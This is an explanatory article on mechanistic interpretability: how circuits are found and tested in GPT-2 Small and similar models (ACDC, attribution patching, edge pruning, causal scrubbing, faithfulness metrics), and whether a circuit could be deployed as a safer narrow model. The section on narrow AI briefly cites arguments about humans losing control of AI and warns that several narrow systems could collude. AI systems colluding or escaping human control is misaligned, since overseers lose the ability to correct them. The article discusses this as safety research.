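# Deploying circuits in place of the full neural network: can a discovered subnetwork be a safer model?

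## What a circuit is and why someone would deploy one

A circuit is a small part of a trained neural network that appears to carry out one task, such as working out which of two people in a sentence received a gift. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside neural networks, look for circuits to explain how a network produces its outputs. Some have also suggested running the circuit on its own, without the rest of the network. The result would be a small model with just one of the large model's skills. Supporters of the idea expect such a model to be cheaper to run and safer.

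Most of this work is on transformers, the architecture behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The standard example comes from GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019 that is tiny by today's standards.

### The transformer as a graph

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. A transformer keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. This vector starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the text, and each layer adds another vector to it. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

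Attention heads and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers do the adding. An attention head moves information between token positions. For each position, it computes a set of weights over the text so far and adds a weighted mix of the information there. An MLP layer, also called a feed-forward layer, works on each position separately and transforms what is already in the vector. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by one MLP layer, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP layers.

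Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the residual stream as the input encoding plus the outputs of all components so far. After three layers, for instance, it is

h₃ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + a₃ + m₃

where h₀ is the input encoding, a₁ is the combined output of the attention heads in layer 1, m₁ is the output of that layer's MLP, and so on. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation.) Every earlier output remains a term in the sum. A head in layer 9 therefore receives the output of a head in layer 2 directly, as well as in whatever form the layers between have reworked it.

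Researchers can draw the model as a graph in which the components are nodes and an edge runs from each component to every later one that reads its output, including those many layers away. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses a graph of GPT-2 Small with 32,000 edges. The number of edges depends on how finely researchers divide the model. They may treat whole attention heads and MLP layers as nodes, split each head into its parts, go down to single neurons, or give every token position its own set of nodes.

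*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour of the model. "Responsible" has a definite meaning only once we specify the behaviour and a way to run the subgraph without relying on the rest of the model.

### The missing name

Wang and colleagues studied a behaviour called indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

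To study it, they generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The task distribution is the set of prompts that such a procedure can produce. Strictly, experimental results about a circuit hold only for prompts from that distribution, which excludes sentences with three names or an unusual word order.

Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads that are together responsible for most of the model's performance on the task. These heads, as they describe them, closely follow the simple procedure. Some heads detect that a name has already appeared and pass this signal to other heads, which steer attention away from the repeated name. The last heads then copy the name they still attend to into the output. A few heads in the circuit make the correct answer less likely, possibly because hedging lowers the model's loss when it is wrong.

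### Running a circuit without the rest

Researchers usually run a circuit by running the whole model and ablating everything outside the circuit, which means replacing each outside signal with one that carries no information about the current input. The replacement can take several forms.

Zero ablation, the simplest choice, sets the signal to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the average output of an earlier one as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

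Mean ablation replaces a signal with its average over many prompts, and the choice of prompts matters. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would still carry the information that some name is duplicated, which is part of what the circuit has to compute. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, David gave a drink to". They averaged within each template to preserve the grammatical information at each position.

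Resample ablation substitutes the signal that the same component or edge produces on one other prompt, such as the three-name sentence. Conmy and colleagues prefer it, citing an argument that zeros and averages push the model into internal states far from any that real text produces. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses it to define a circuit's output as the probability distribution over next tokens that results when edges inside the circuit carry signals from the actual prompt and all other edges carry signals from an altered prompt.

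The choice of ablation matters for deployment because a zero or an average is the same for every input, so an engineer can delete the component and leave at most a constant in its place. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) did this in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, which they describe as the first attempt to cut circuits out for separate use. A resampled signal normally changes with each prompt, and computing it requires running the full model on an altered version of that prompt. An engineer therefore cannot infer from good results under resample ablation how the circuit will perform with constants in place of the deleted components.

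### Two ways to score the output

Logit difference is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 for GPT-2 Small over 100,000 IOI prompts. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John" (e^3.56).

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical. Suppose that the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.50, "John" 0.10 and all other words together 0.40, while the circuit gives them 0.25, 0.05 and 0.70. In both cases "Mary" is five times as probable as "John", so the logit difference is the same, about 1.6. The KL divergence is

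0.50 × ln(0.50/0.25) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.05) + 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.70) ≈ 0.19

because the circuit puts much more of its probability on other words.

The measures give different results even for the full GPT-2 Small model. Wang and colleagues found that it scores the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, yet gives the right name a probability of only 49% on average. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) audits the same model on the paper's own set of IOI prompts and reports an accuracy of 79.7%. A model can rank "Mary" well above "John" and still give some third word a higher probability than either. Someone studying how the model chooses between the two names can ignore that third word, but it would appear in the output that users of a deployed circuit see.

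### The case for a narrow model

García-Carrasco and colleagues extract circuits mainly to get a smaller, faster model, but they also give a safety reason. A company that deploys a whole language model for a single task also deploys parts the task does not need, which make the system harder to understand and may create security holes.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) make a broader version of this argument in *On the creation of narrow AI*. A coding assistant built on a general model holds a lot of knowledge that it never needs for coding. A narrow system might have fewer dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Its mechanisms might also be easier to understand and its properties easier to verify. More speculatively, they argue that an economy of narrow "tool AI" systems could lower the risk that people lose control of AI,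 because acting autonomously in the world takes a wide range of skills.

This view of narrowness has wide support. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, state that risk generally rises with a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence within a domain. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in one domain and easy to control. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would be autonomous and intelligent, but in their view its risk of loss of control would be negligible because it could only drive. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) discusses narrow systems made from a generalist model by distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one). It concludes that such systems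 might be safe if their limits keep the risk of losing control small enough, but warns that several narrow systems could collude.

However, AlphaFold is a weaker precedent for circuits than it looks. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on AI in policing, also recommends narrow tools where they are available, but it attributes much of their safety to their being built for a bounded task, with defined data and measurable outputs. A circuit from a general model instead has weights trained on text of every sort, and only the prompts that researchers used to select it were narrow.

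Michaud and colleagues reason that if a model's generality comes from many varied task-specific circuits, transferring the relevant ones should in principle produce a competent specialist. If its generality comes from a single unified algorithm, a narrow system as strong as a general one could be hard to make.

The safety case for deploying a circuit, then, depends on three separate claims:

- **The circuit does the task.** It has to perform about as well as the full model, by itself, on the inputs that users will send. Barez and colleagues caution that the graphs researchers find may capture only a subset of the computation behind a behaviour.
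- **The circuit lacks the full model's other abilities.** This is hard to establish by testing alone, since, as Barez and colleagues point out, behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent.
- **People can understand or verify the circuit.** To understand it is to be able to say what its parts do and to predict its behaviour from that. To verify it is to prove mathematically that it meets some condition on every input in a given set. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), methods of proof cannot currently be scaled to large models, which is a large part of the appeal of a small one.

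Evidence for one claim does not establish the others. For example, a circuit could complete every indirect object identification (IOI) sentence correctly and still retain most of the facts that the full model had learned.

### Explaining a model and replacing it

Most published circuits come from attempts to explain a model. Conmy and colleagues say that speed is not their goal and that their techniques generally slow the model down. In this kind of work, the full model stays in use and the circuit is a hypothesis about it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) discusses one application called "microscope AI", in which people study a network to learn what it has found out about the world. For example, researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. An explanation can be useful in this way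 even if it is incomplete, but a circuit that replaces the model produces every answer without whatever the researchers left out.

The IOI circuit shows how much the two aims can differ. Its 26 heads, counted only at the token positions where they matter, are 1.1% of all the pairs of heads and positions in GPT-2 Small. This figure leaves out the MLP layers, because Wang and colleagues looked only at attention heads and left every MLP layer running. When they knocked out all the MLP layers after the first, the model could no longer do the task. The MLP layers together hold two thirds of the weights between the model's input encoding and its output step, so a standalone model with all of them and the 26 heads would keep about 73% of these weights. It would probably also keep much of the original model's factual knowledge, since MLP layers appear to play a large part in recalling facts.

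Most experiments on circuits run the full model with everything outside the circuit ablated. This setup can be called a masked model. It still contains all the weights, so anyone who can remove the mask has the full model back. An extracted circuit is a smaller model without the outside weights. A masked model can provide evidence that a circuit does its task, but the claim that other abilities are missing requires an extracted circuit, at least where someone might tamper with the system. Even then, extraction removes only what lay outside the circuit. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues report the same of attention heads, so a head kept because it helps to pick out "Mary" may also serve tasks that nobody meant to keep.

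## How circuits are found, and how causal scrubbing tests them

Wang and colleagues found the 26 heads of the IOI circuit by hand, using path patching. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, describes path patching as an intervention on one path through the model that leaves the rest of the network untouched. If changing the signal on that path changes the output, the path matters for the task. This search is slow, and anyone who wanted to deploy circuits for a hundred tasks would have to repeat it for each one, so several research groups have automated it.

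For all the automatic methods, researchers supply prompts on which the model does the task, a corrupted version of each prompt, and a measure of how well a circuit performs. A corrupted prompt closely resembles the original but does not call for the same answer. For the IOI task, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", so the prompt no longer favors "Mary" over "John" as the answer.

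### Testing one edge at a time

Conmy and colleagues call their algorithm Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC). *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a recent survey, uses it as the main example of an automated search. Researchers still choose the task, the prompts and how finely to divide the model. ACDC then works backwards through the graph:

1. It runs the full model on the corrupted prompts and stores the signals.
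2. It starts with a circuit that contains every edge, and goes to the output node.
3. It takes one edge that enters this node, replaces the edge's signal with the stored corrupted one, and runs the model on the original prompts.
4. It measures the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's output. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold, the edge is out for good and carries the corrupted signal from then on. Otherwise the edge stays.
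5. It repeats this for every other edge into the node, then moves to the next node back, until it reaches the input.

Written as a rule, with G for the full model, H for the current circuit and τ for the threshold, ACDC removes an edge e if

KL(G ‖ H without e) − KL(G ‖ H) < τ

Suppose τ is 0.06 and the current circuit has a KL divergence of 0.10. If removing an edge raises this to 0.13, ACDC drops the edge, and 0.13 becomes the new starting point. If removing the next edge would raise it to 0.25, that edge stays. Because τ limits only the rise from each removal, many small rises can add up to a large one. Working backwards helps because once ACDC has removed all the edges leading out of a component, that component can no longer affect the output. Removing the edges into it then changes nothing, so the component drops out completely.

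The best-known result is on a task called Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 Small should continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand. They covered all five types of component in the manual circuit. For this run, Conmy and colleagues replaced KL divergence with a task-specific measure, the probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones. Their reconstruction of the manual circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC recovered about a quarter of it. Some of the rest may be superfluous, since they built the reconstruction by connecting whole groups of components to each other.

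On IOI, using 50 sentences from a single template, ACDC returned a circuit with nine attention heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. The run took eight minutes on one GPU. With a threshold about 14 times lower, ACDC kept 443 edges. This larger circuit included some of the heads that make the correct name less likely, which the smaller circuit lacked, as well as heads that Wang and colleagues had not found. The algorithm doesn't determine which threshold is right, so someone who wanted to deploy the circuit would have to choose one by testing how well the resulting circuit performs.

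Agreement with a human analysis is a poor substitute for such a test. Conmy and colleagues also ran ACDC on a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions by predicting the next variable name. The full model's average logit difference between right and wrong names is 0.48. ACDC found a 34-edge circuit that closely resembles a 37-edge circuit that human researchers had proposed. Both may be good rough descriptions of how the model works, but neither can do the task. On average they score the wrong name above the right one, with logit differences of −1.7 and −1.6. At a lower threshold, ACDC kept 258 of the 1,377 edges, and the logit difference rose to 0.58.

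ACDC can also miss a part that duplicates another. Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer in which either of two heads is enough to produce the correct output. ACDC removes whichever head it tests first, because the other still produces that output, and then has to keep the second. Which head it keeps makes no difference on the prompts used for the search, but two heads that have the same effect on those prompts may have different effects on others.

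### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC tests edges one by one, so its running time grows with the number of edges, and each test takes longer in a larger model. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) presents edge attribution patching (EAP), which avoids most of this work by estimating the effect of each replacement.

It relies on gradients, which measure how fast a loss changes when a number inside the network changes slightly. The loss here is any score that is low when the model does the task well, such as the logit difference with its sign reversed. A single backward pass, the same calculation that developers use in training, gives the gradient at every point in the network. For an edge from component u to component v, in the notation of Hanna and colleagues slightly adapted, the score is

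score(u→v) = (y′ᵤ − yᵤ) · ∇ᵥL(x)

where yᵤ is the output of u on the original prompt x, y′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and ∇ᵥL(x) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of v. The dot stands for multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. The formula takes the size of the change in the signal and multiplies it by how sensitive the loss is to such a change. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, however many edges the model has. Researchers then rank the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keep as many as they want.

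The estimate would be exact if the loss changed linearly as the signal moved from its original to its corrupted value, but in a real network the loss usually doesn't change that way. On the Python documentation task, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation (R² = 0.27) between the estimates and the true effects of replacing each edge's signal. Even so, EAP did better overall than ACDC across three tasks at recovering circuits that people had found by hand. Syed and colleagues recommend running ACDC on the edges that EAP keeps, which worked better than EAP alone.

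EAP fails most clearly where the gradient is zero. Suppose an edge's signal is the input number x, and the loss is 1 − x for x below 1 and zero otherwise. The original input is 2 and the corrupted input is 0, so corrupting the edge raises the loss from 0 to 1. But the gradient of the loss at x = 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of (0 − 2) × 0 = 0, as if the edge did not matter.

Hanna and colleagues correct this error by borrowing a technique called integrated gradients. Their version, EAP-IG, blends the original and corrupted inputs in several proportions and averages the gradients at these points:

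score(u→v) = (y′ᵤ − yᵤ) · (1/n) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(x′ + (k/n)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to n

Here x and x′ are the numerical encodings of the two prompts, because words can't be blended directly. Hanna and colleagues use n = 5, which in the example gives the points 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradient is −1 at 0.4 and 0.8 and zero at the other three, so the average is −0.4. The score is therefore (0 − 2) × (−0.4) = 0.8, compared with a true effect of 1.

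The correction also makes KL divergence usable. With nothing replaced, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, where the gradient is also zero, so EAP would score every edge at zero. Blended inputs avoid this by moving the calculation away from the minimum.

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 Small by running the circuits and measuring their output. EAP-IG circuits matched the full model at least as well as EAP circuits did. Circuits chosen with the true effects were sometimes better than both. EAP-IG is about five times slower than EAP in theory, but still much faster than testing tens of thousands of edges separately.

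### Learning which edges to keep

ACDC and EAP judge edges individually, although the importance of an edge can depend on which others are present. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead search for a good set of edges as a whole. They give every edge a mask value m between 0 and 1 and feed each component v a mixture of original and corrupted signals:

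input to v = Σᵤ [mᵤᵥ yᵤ + (1 − mᵤᵥ) y′ᵤ]

When m is 1, the edge carries its normal signal, and when m is 0, it carries the corrupted one. Training adjusts only the mask values and leaves the model's weights fixed. One term in the objective penalizes KL divergence from the full model, and a second pushes the share of removed edges towards a target that rises gradually during training. At the end, Bhaskar and colleagues round every mask value to 0 or 1, and the edges with a 1 form the circuit.

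They also changed how researchers test the result. Earlier studies had evaluated circuits on the same examples they used to find them. Bhaskar and colleagues used separate prompts for testing, including more than 36,000 for a version of IOI with 30 templates. On this version, they compared circuits from which each method had removed about 96.6% of the edges:

| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time, 200 examples | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time, 100,000 examples |
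|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | too slow to run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Bhaskar and colleagues put the divergence of a random choice between the two names at 0.69, so the circuits from ACDC and EAP were worse than chance by this measure. ACDC had done much better on a single template. The inputs to a deployed circuit would vary far more than 30 templates do.

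Bhaskar and colleagues also tested Edge Pruning on two small transformers whose circuits were known in advance, because they were made with Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into the weights of a network. It found exactly the right edges in both. In GPT-2 Small, where the true circuit is unknown, they ran it 12 times on each of three tasks from different random starting points. The circuits were about equally good, but any two typically shared only 50–70% of their combined edges. If several different circuits pass the same test, passing it does not show that any one of them is the mechanism the full model uses.

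*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) adapts the method to a GPT-2-style model that predicts numerical sequences, replacing KL divergence with squared error. The circuits for predicting two consecutive items shared no edges, which suggests that even neighbouring steps of one task may require separate mechanisms.

The largest experiment by Bhaskar and colleagues used CodeLlama-13B, a coding model with 13 billion parameters, more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 Small. The model had to evaluate logical expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)", each with three to six True or False values. They found one circuit using prompts that gave an instruction and another using "few-shot" prompts, which show three solved examples first. Each circuit leaves out more than 99.96% of the model's edges.

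They measured the circuit's accuracy, the share of expressions for which it gives the correct value, and its exact match, the share for which it gives the same answer as the full model, right or wrong.

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, few-shot | Exact match, instruction | Exact match, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% | 100% | 100% |
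| Found with instructions | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% | 90.00% | 79.00% |
| Found with few-shot prompts | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% | 84.50% | 91.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% | 79.75% | 72.50% |

Each circuit comes within three percentage points of the full model's accuracy on the type of prompt used to find it. But the circuit found with instructions gives a different answer from the full model on one expression in ten. Its accuracy falls by less than that, presumably because some of the changes turn wrong answers into right ones. When the same kind of problem comes with solved examples instead of an instruction, this circuit's accuracy is almost 15 points lower than the full model's.

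The 99.96% figure refers to edges, which are connections and contain no weights, so it doesn't measure a reduction in the model's size. The weights are in the components, and a component with a single surviving edge still needs its weights. During these tests, the full CodeLlama-13B also ran alongside the circuit to supply the corrupted signals. The search for each circuit took about 35 hours on 32 high-end GPUs.

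Even with so few edges, the model was still hard to understand. Bhaskar and colleagues interpreted only a small part of one circuit, a pair of heads that seem to work together to evaluate "a and b" or "a or b". They say circuits with more than 1,000 edges are still difficult to interpret.

### Testing what the parts compute

These search methods indicate which connections matter but not what information they carry, whereas causal scrubbing tests both. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced the method in *Causal Scrubbing* in 2022 as a general test for explanations of neural networks. Redwood's work inspired ACDC.

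The test requires a precise hypothesis with three parts. The first is a graph of the model's computation, including the loss. The second is a simpler, human-readable graph in which each node computes a feature of the input, such as "the first number is greater than 3". The third is a map from the nodes of the simpler graph to the parts of the model that supposedly represent them. The hypothesis implies that any part of the model without a counterpart in the simpler graph is irrelevant to the task.

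If such a hypothesis is correct, replacing certain activations (components' outputs for a given input) should not hurt the model's performance. If a component's activation represents only whether the first number is greater than 3, researchers can replace it with its activation on any other input for which the answer is the same. If a component is irrelevant, they can use its activation on any input. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis permits, all at once, and measures how much worse the model performs.

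*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, illustrates the method with a model that reads three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, B whether the second is, and D whether at least one of them is, and that component C and the third number do not matter.

Take the input (5, 6, 7), whose correct label is "true". The procedure starts at the output and works back:

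1. D should be "yes" for this input. The procedure draws another input at random for which D should also be "yes", say (8, 0, 4).
2. For (8, 0, 4), A should be "yes" and B should be "no". The procedure draws a new input for each: (9, 1, 2), which agrees on A, and (7, 2, 6), which agrees on B.
3. It draws any input at all for C, say (1, 3, 5).
4. It runs the model's real component A with 9 as the first number, and takes the second and third numbers from yet another random input. It runs B in the same way, with 2 as the second number.
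5. It feeds these activations into the real component D and compares the final output with the label of the original input, "true".

None of the original numbers has reached the output. If the hypothesis is right, the model should still answer "true", because A signals "yes", which is enough for D. Suppose instead that A responds only to numbers greater than 5. The procedure would sometimes replace a 9 in the original input with a 4, because the hypothesis treats the two as equivalent. A would then give the wrong signal, and the average loss would rise.

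To turn the loss into a score, Redwood Research compares it with two reference points:

loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model) × 100%

L_model is the loss of the unaltered model, and L_scrubbed is the average loss after the replacements. L_random is the loss when the model's outputs are randomly matched with labels from other inputs. The score is 100% for a perfect hypothesis and about 0% for one that captures nothing. *Causal scrubbing* warns in its appendix that the score is not very meaningful as a fraction. It can be negative or exceed 100%, and the random baseline is worse than a sensible guess made without seeing the input.

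### Balanced parentheses and repeated text

Redwood Research first applied the method to a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced, as "(())" is and "())(" is not. The researchers had already studied this model and believed that they understood it. They divided their explanation into claims:

- Three heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of open and closed ones. The other checks that no parenthesis closes before it has opened.
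- The two counting heads get their information from the first position in the string, where an earlier head has stored the proportion of open parentheses.
- The remaining head works from a separate check at each position in the string.

The general claim about the three heads recovered 88% of the loss when combined with the details of the counting heads, and 84% when combined with the details of the other head. All the claims together recovered 72%. The score falls as the explanation becomes more specific, because a more specific hypothesis allows more replacements, and each replacement can expose an error. Testing the full hypothesis combined activations from up to 51 different inputs in a single run.

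The score of 72% is calculated from losses of 0.0003 for the unaltered model, 4.30 for the random baseline, and 1.22 for the model under the full set of replacements. About 26% of the strings in the data were balanced, and a program that ignored its input and always gave a 26% probability of "balanced" would do better, with a loss of 0.57 and a score of about 87%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the hypothesis, because the original model is extremely confident and this measure of loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. After the replacements, the model still classified 82% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". That is informative evidence about how the model works, but a product meant to check parentheses would be useless at that level of performance.

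The other experiment concerned induction, a pattern in which a model continues repeated text. After reading "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", the model predicts "ley" because "ley" followed "Durs" earlier. The accepted explanation was that a head in one layer records which token came before each position, and a head in the next layer uses this record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

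Redwood Research tested this on a two-layer language model with no MLPs, using ordinary web text in which induction was likely to help. The simple explanation recovered only 35% of the loss. The researchers then revised it to let the later head match three consecutive tokens instead of one and receive more information from the first layer, and to treat three first-layer heads that attend to repeated tokens as a special case. The revised explanation recovered 86%.

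The method was most useful in this experiment because it exposed large gaps in an explanation that many researchers had accepted. The repairs made the explanation longer and less tidy, and some of them only allowed more information through without specifying what it was. A hypothesis can always score better by claiming less, and one that permitted no replacements would recover 100% without explaining anything.

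A wrong explanation can also pass causal scrubbing. If two features always occur together in the data, the test cannot show which one a component detects. This could matter a great deal for a deployed circuit, because users may send inputs that contain only one of the features. A hypothesis can also score too well if it leaves out components that make the correct answer less likely, as some heads in the IOI circuit do.

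A researcher who helped develop causal scrubbing later wrote a sceptical review of it. The reviewer considers the work's main contribution to be negative results about interpretability, which led the team to stop working in the field a few months later. The reviewer also thinks nobody has ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model. Another researcher replied that explanations of small models trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well under causal scrubbing. Those are also toy models, so the reply is consistent with the reviewer's view.

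A reader then asked whether the same pessimism applied to circuits without labels, like those from ACDC, if people only wanted them to perform well on some task. The researcher who answered had no strong opinion and thought it would depend on the model's architecture and how small the circuit had to be.

### A verdict on a hypothesis

Causal scrubbing measures how well a hypothesis fits the full model on a dataset. Even a perfect score would not yield a smaller model to deploy, and computing the score takes all the model's weights and considerably more computation than running the model normally.

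The procedure also needs a stored set of other inputs. Each time it runs, it has to find stored inputs that match the current one on the hypothesised features, and there may be none. Redwood Research gives the example of a hypothesis about text with a particular first name at three exact positions and a particular surname at the positions that follow. There is probably only one such text on the web. A system that answered users this way would have to work out the features of each new prompt, search a database for matches, and run parts of the network on them. Because the matches are chosen at random, the same prompt could get different answers.

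Working out the features can make the network redundant. In the parentheses experiment, the simple graph computes whether the string is balanced with perfect accuracy, so anyone who has the graph can write a short program to replace the transformer, but few tasks that people want a language model for have such a program.

Separating the paths also takes computation. A component's output may reach the final answer by several routes, and a hypothesis may attach different features to each. To test it, researchers have to treat every route as a separate copy of the computation with its own input. Conmy and colleagues point out that the number of paths grows exponentially and that each path needs part of a forward pass. GPT-2 Small has 24 layers if attention and MLP layers count separately. A path can pass through or skip each layer, so there are 2²⁴ (about 17 million) paths, even before dividing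 the attention layers into heads. A hypothesis that treats most of the network as irrelevant needs far fewer copies, but a detailed account of the whole model could need them all.

Causal scrubbing resamples activations instead of deleting them. Redwood Research objects to zero and mean ablation partly because they replace the model with a slightly different one, when the aim is to test a claim about the original. But someone who wants to deploy a circuit intends to make that replacement.

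ACDC avoids most of this work because it tests a much simpler kind of hypothesis. Conmy and colleagues describe each of its steps as a causal scrubbing test of whether a path matters, with no claim about what the path represents. For a given prompt, all the removed edges take their signals from the same corrupted prompt, so ACDC doesn't need to search for matching inputs or copy the network for each path. Running the resulting circuit still takes two passes through the full model, one for each prompt.

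## Faithfulness: how closely a circuit matches the full model

Once a search has returned a circuit, researchers have to check that the circuit works. The usual measure is faithfulness, which describes how closely a circuit's output matches the full model's when everything outside the circuit is ablated. For the IOI task, Wang and colleagues measured the share of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers:

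faithfulness = (C_Mary − C_John) / (M_Mary − M_John) × 100%

Here C_Mary is the circuit's logit for "Mary", M_Mary is the full model's, and the other two terms are the logits for "John".

Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a logit of 15 and "John" a logit of 11, a difference of 4, and the circuit gives them 13 and 10, a difference of 3. The circuit's faithfulness is 3/4, or 75%. This score compares the sizes of the two differences, not how often the circuit is right. In this example, the circuit makes "Mary" about 20 times as probable as "John" (e³), compared with about 55 times for the full model (e⁴). A score below zero means the circuit gives the wrong name the higher logit, and a score above 100% means it favors the right name more strongly than the full model does.

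The 26-head IOI circuit's average logit difference was about 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit that left out both the backup heads and the heads that work against the correct answer, along with a few others. It matched the full model about as well, so the faithfulness score did not show that the omitted heads belonged in the circuit.

The full model itself scores 100%, so a high score cannot show that a circuit has lost any other ability.

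### Scores above 100% and different zero points

A circuit can score above 100% faithfulness if the parts of the model outside it were suppressing the correct answer. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives this explanation for its own circuits, which average 101% at 20 neurons. Researchers disagree about whether to reward such a result. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) describes two common ways to summarise faithfulness across circuits of different sizes. Overshooting raises the score if the measure is the area under the faithfulness curve, but counts as an error if it is the area between the curve and 100%. The second measure is better suited to someone who wants a replacement that behaves like the full model.

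Many recent papers also use a different zero point. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, compares the circuit with the full model's output on a corrupted prompt:

faithfulness = (Y_circuit − Y_corrupt) / (Y_clean − Y_corrupt)

Y is the logit difference between the correct name for the original prompt and the other name. Elimadi's corrupted prompts swap the two names, so Y_corrupt is roughly the negative of Y_clean. With the averages for GPT-2 Small, a circuit with a logit difference of 3.10 would score (3.10 + 3.56) / (3.56 + 3.56), or about 94%, instead of 87%. A circuit that gave both names the same logit would score 50%. Percentages from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers use the same formula and kind of corruption.

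### One circuit, many scores

A figure such as 87% looks like a property of the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that it also depends heavily on how researchers run the test. They listed six choices that every test involves:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate whole components, edges or complete paths
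- what to put in place of the ablated signals
- which token positions to ablate
- whether to remove signals from a run on a normal prompt or restore them in a run on a corrupted one
- whether to do this to the circuit or to everything else

They compared seven well-known papers, and no two had made the same six choices.

They then varied the test for the IOI circuit. Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Scores also rose with the number of sentences used to calculate the averages, and they were higher when the repeated name came first ("John and Mary") than when it came second. Some versions of the test gave scores below 0%. Wang and colleagues had defined their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions. The version of the test that best fits their hypothesis therefore ablates all other edges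 and respects those positions, and it gave a median score well over 100%.

A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 on the first and 1 on the second. Averaging the logit differences first, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 2 for the circuit and 2.25 for the full model, so the score is 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, for an average of 137.5%. Miller and colleagues also got substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit when they calculated the percentages first.

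Ablating edges can lower the score as well as raise it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested circuits in the Pythia family of language models on copying a token from earlier in a random sequence. Keeping every output of each component in the circuit, instead of only the selected edges, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Deleting whole components to build a small model still lets each remaining component read everything that earlier ones write to the residual stream, so testing only the selected edges would evaluate a different model.

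### Averages and individual prompts

Miller and colleagues found that scores still varied widely between prompts when they kept the test the same. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the IOI circuit matches the full model on average but not on many individual examples, and they urged researchers to report the worst case as well as the average.

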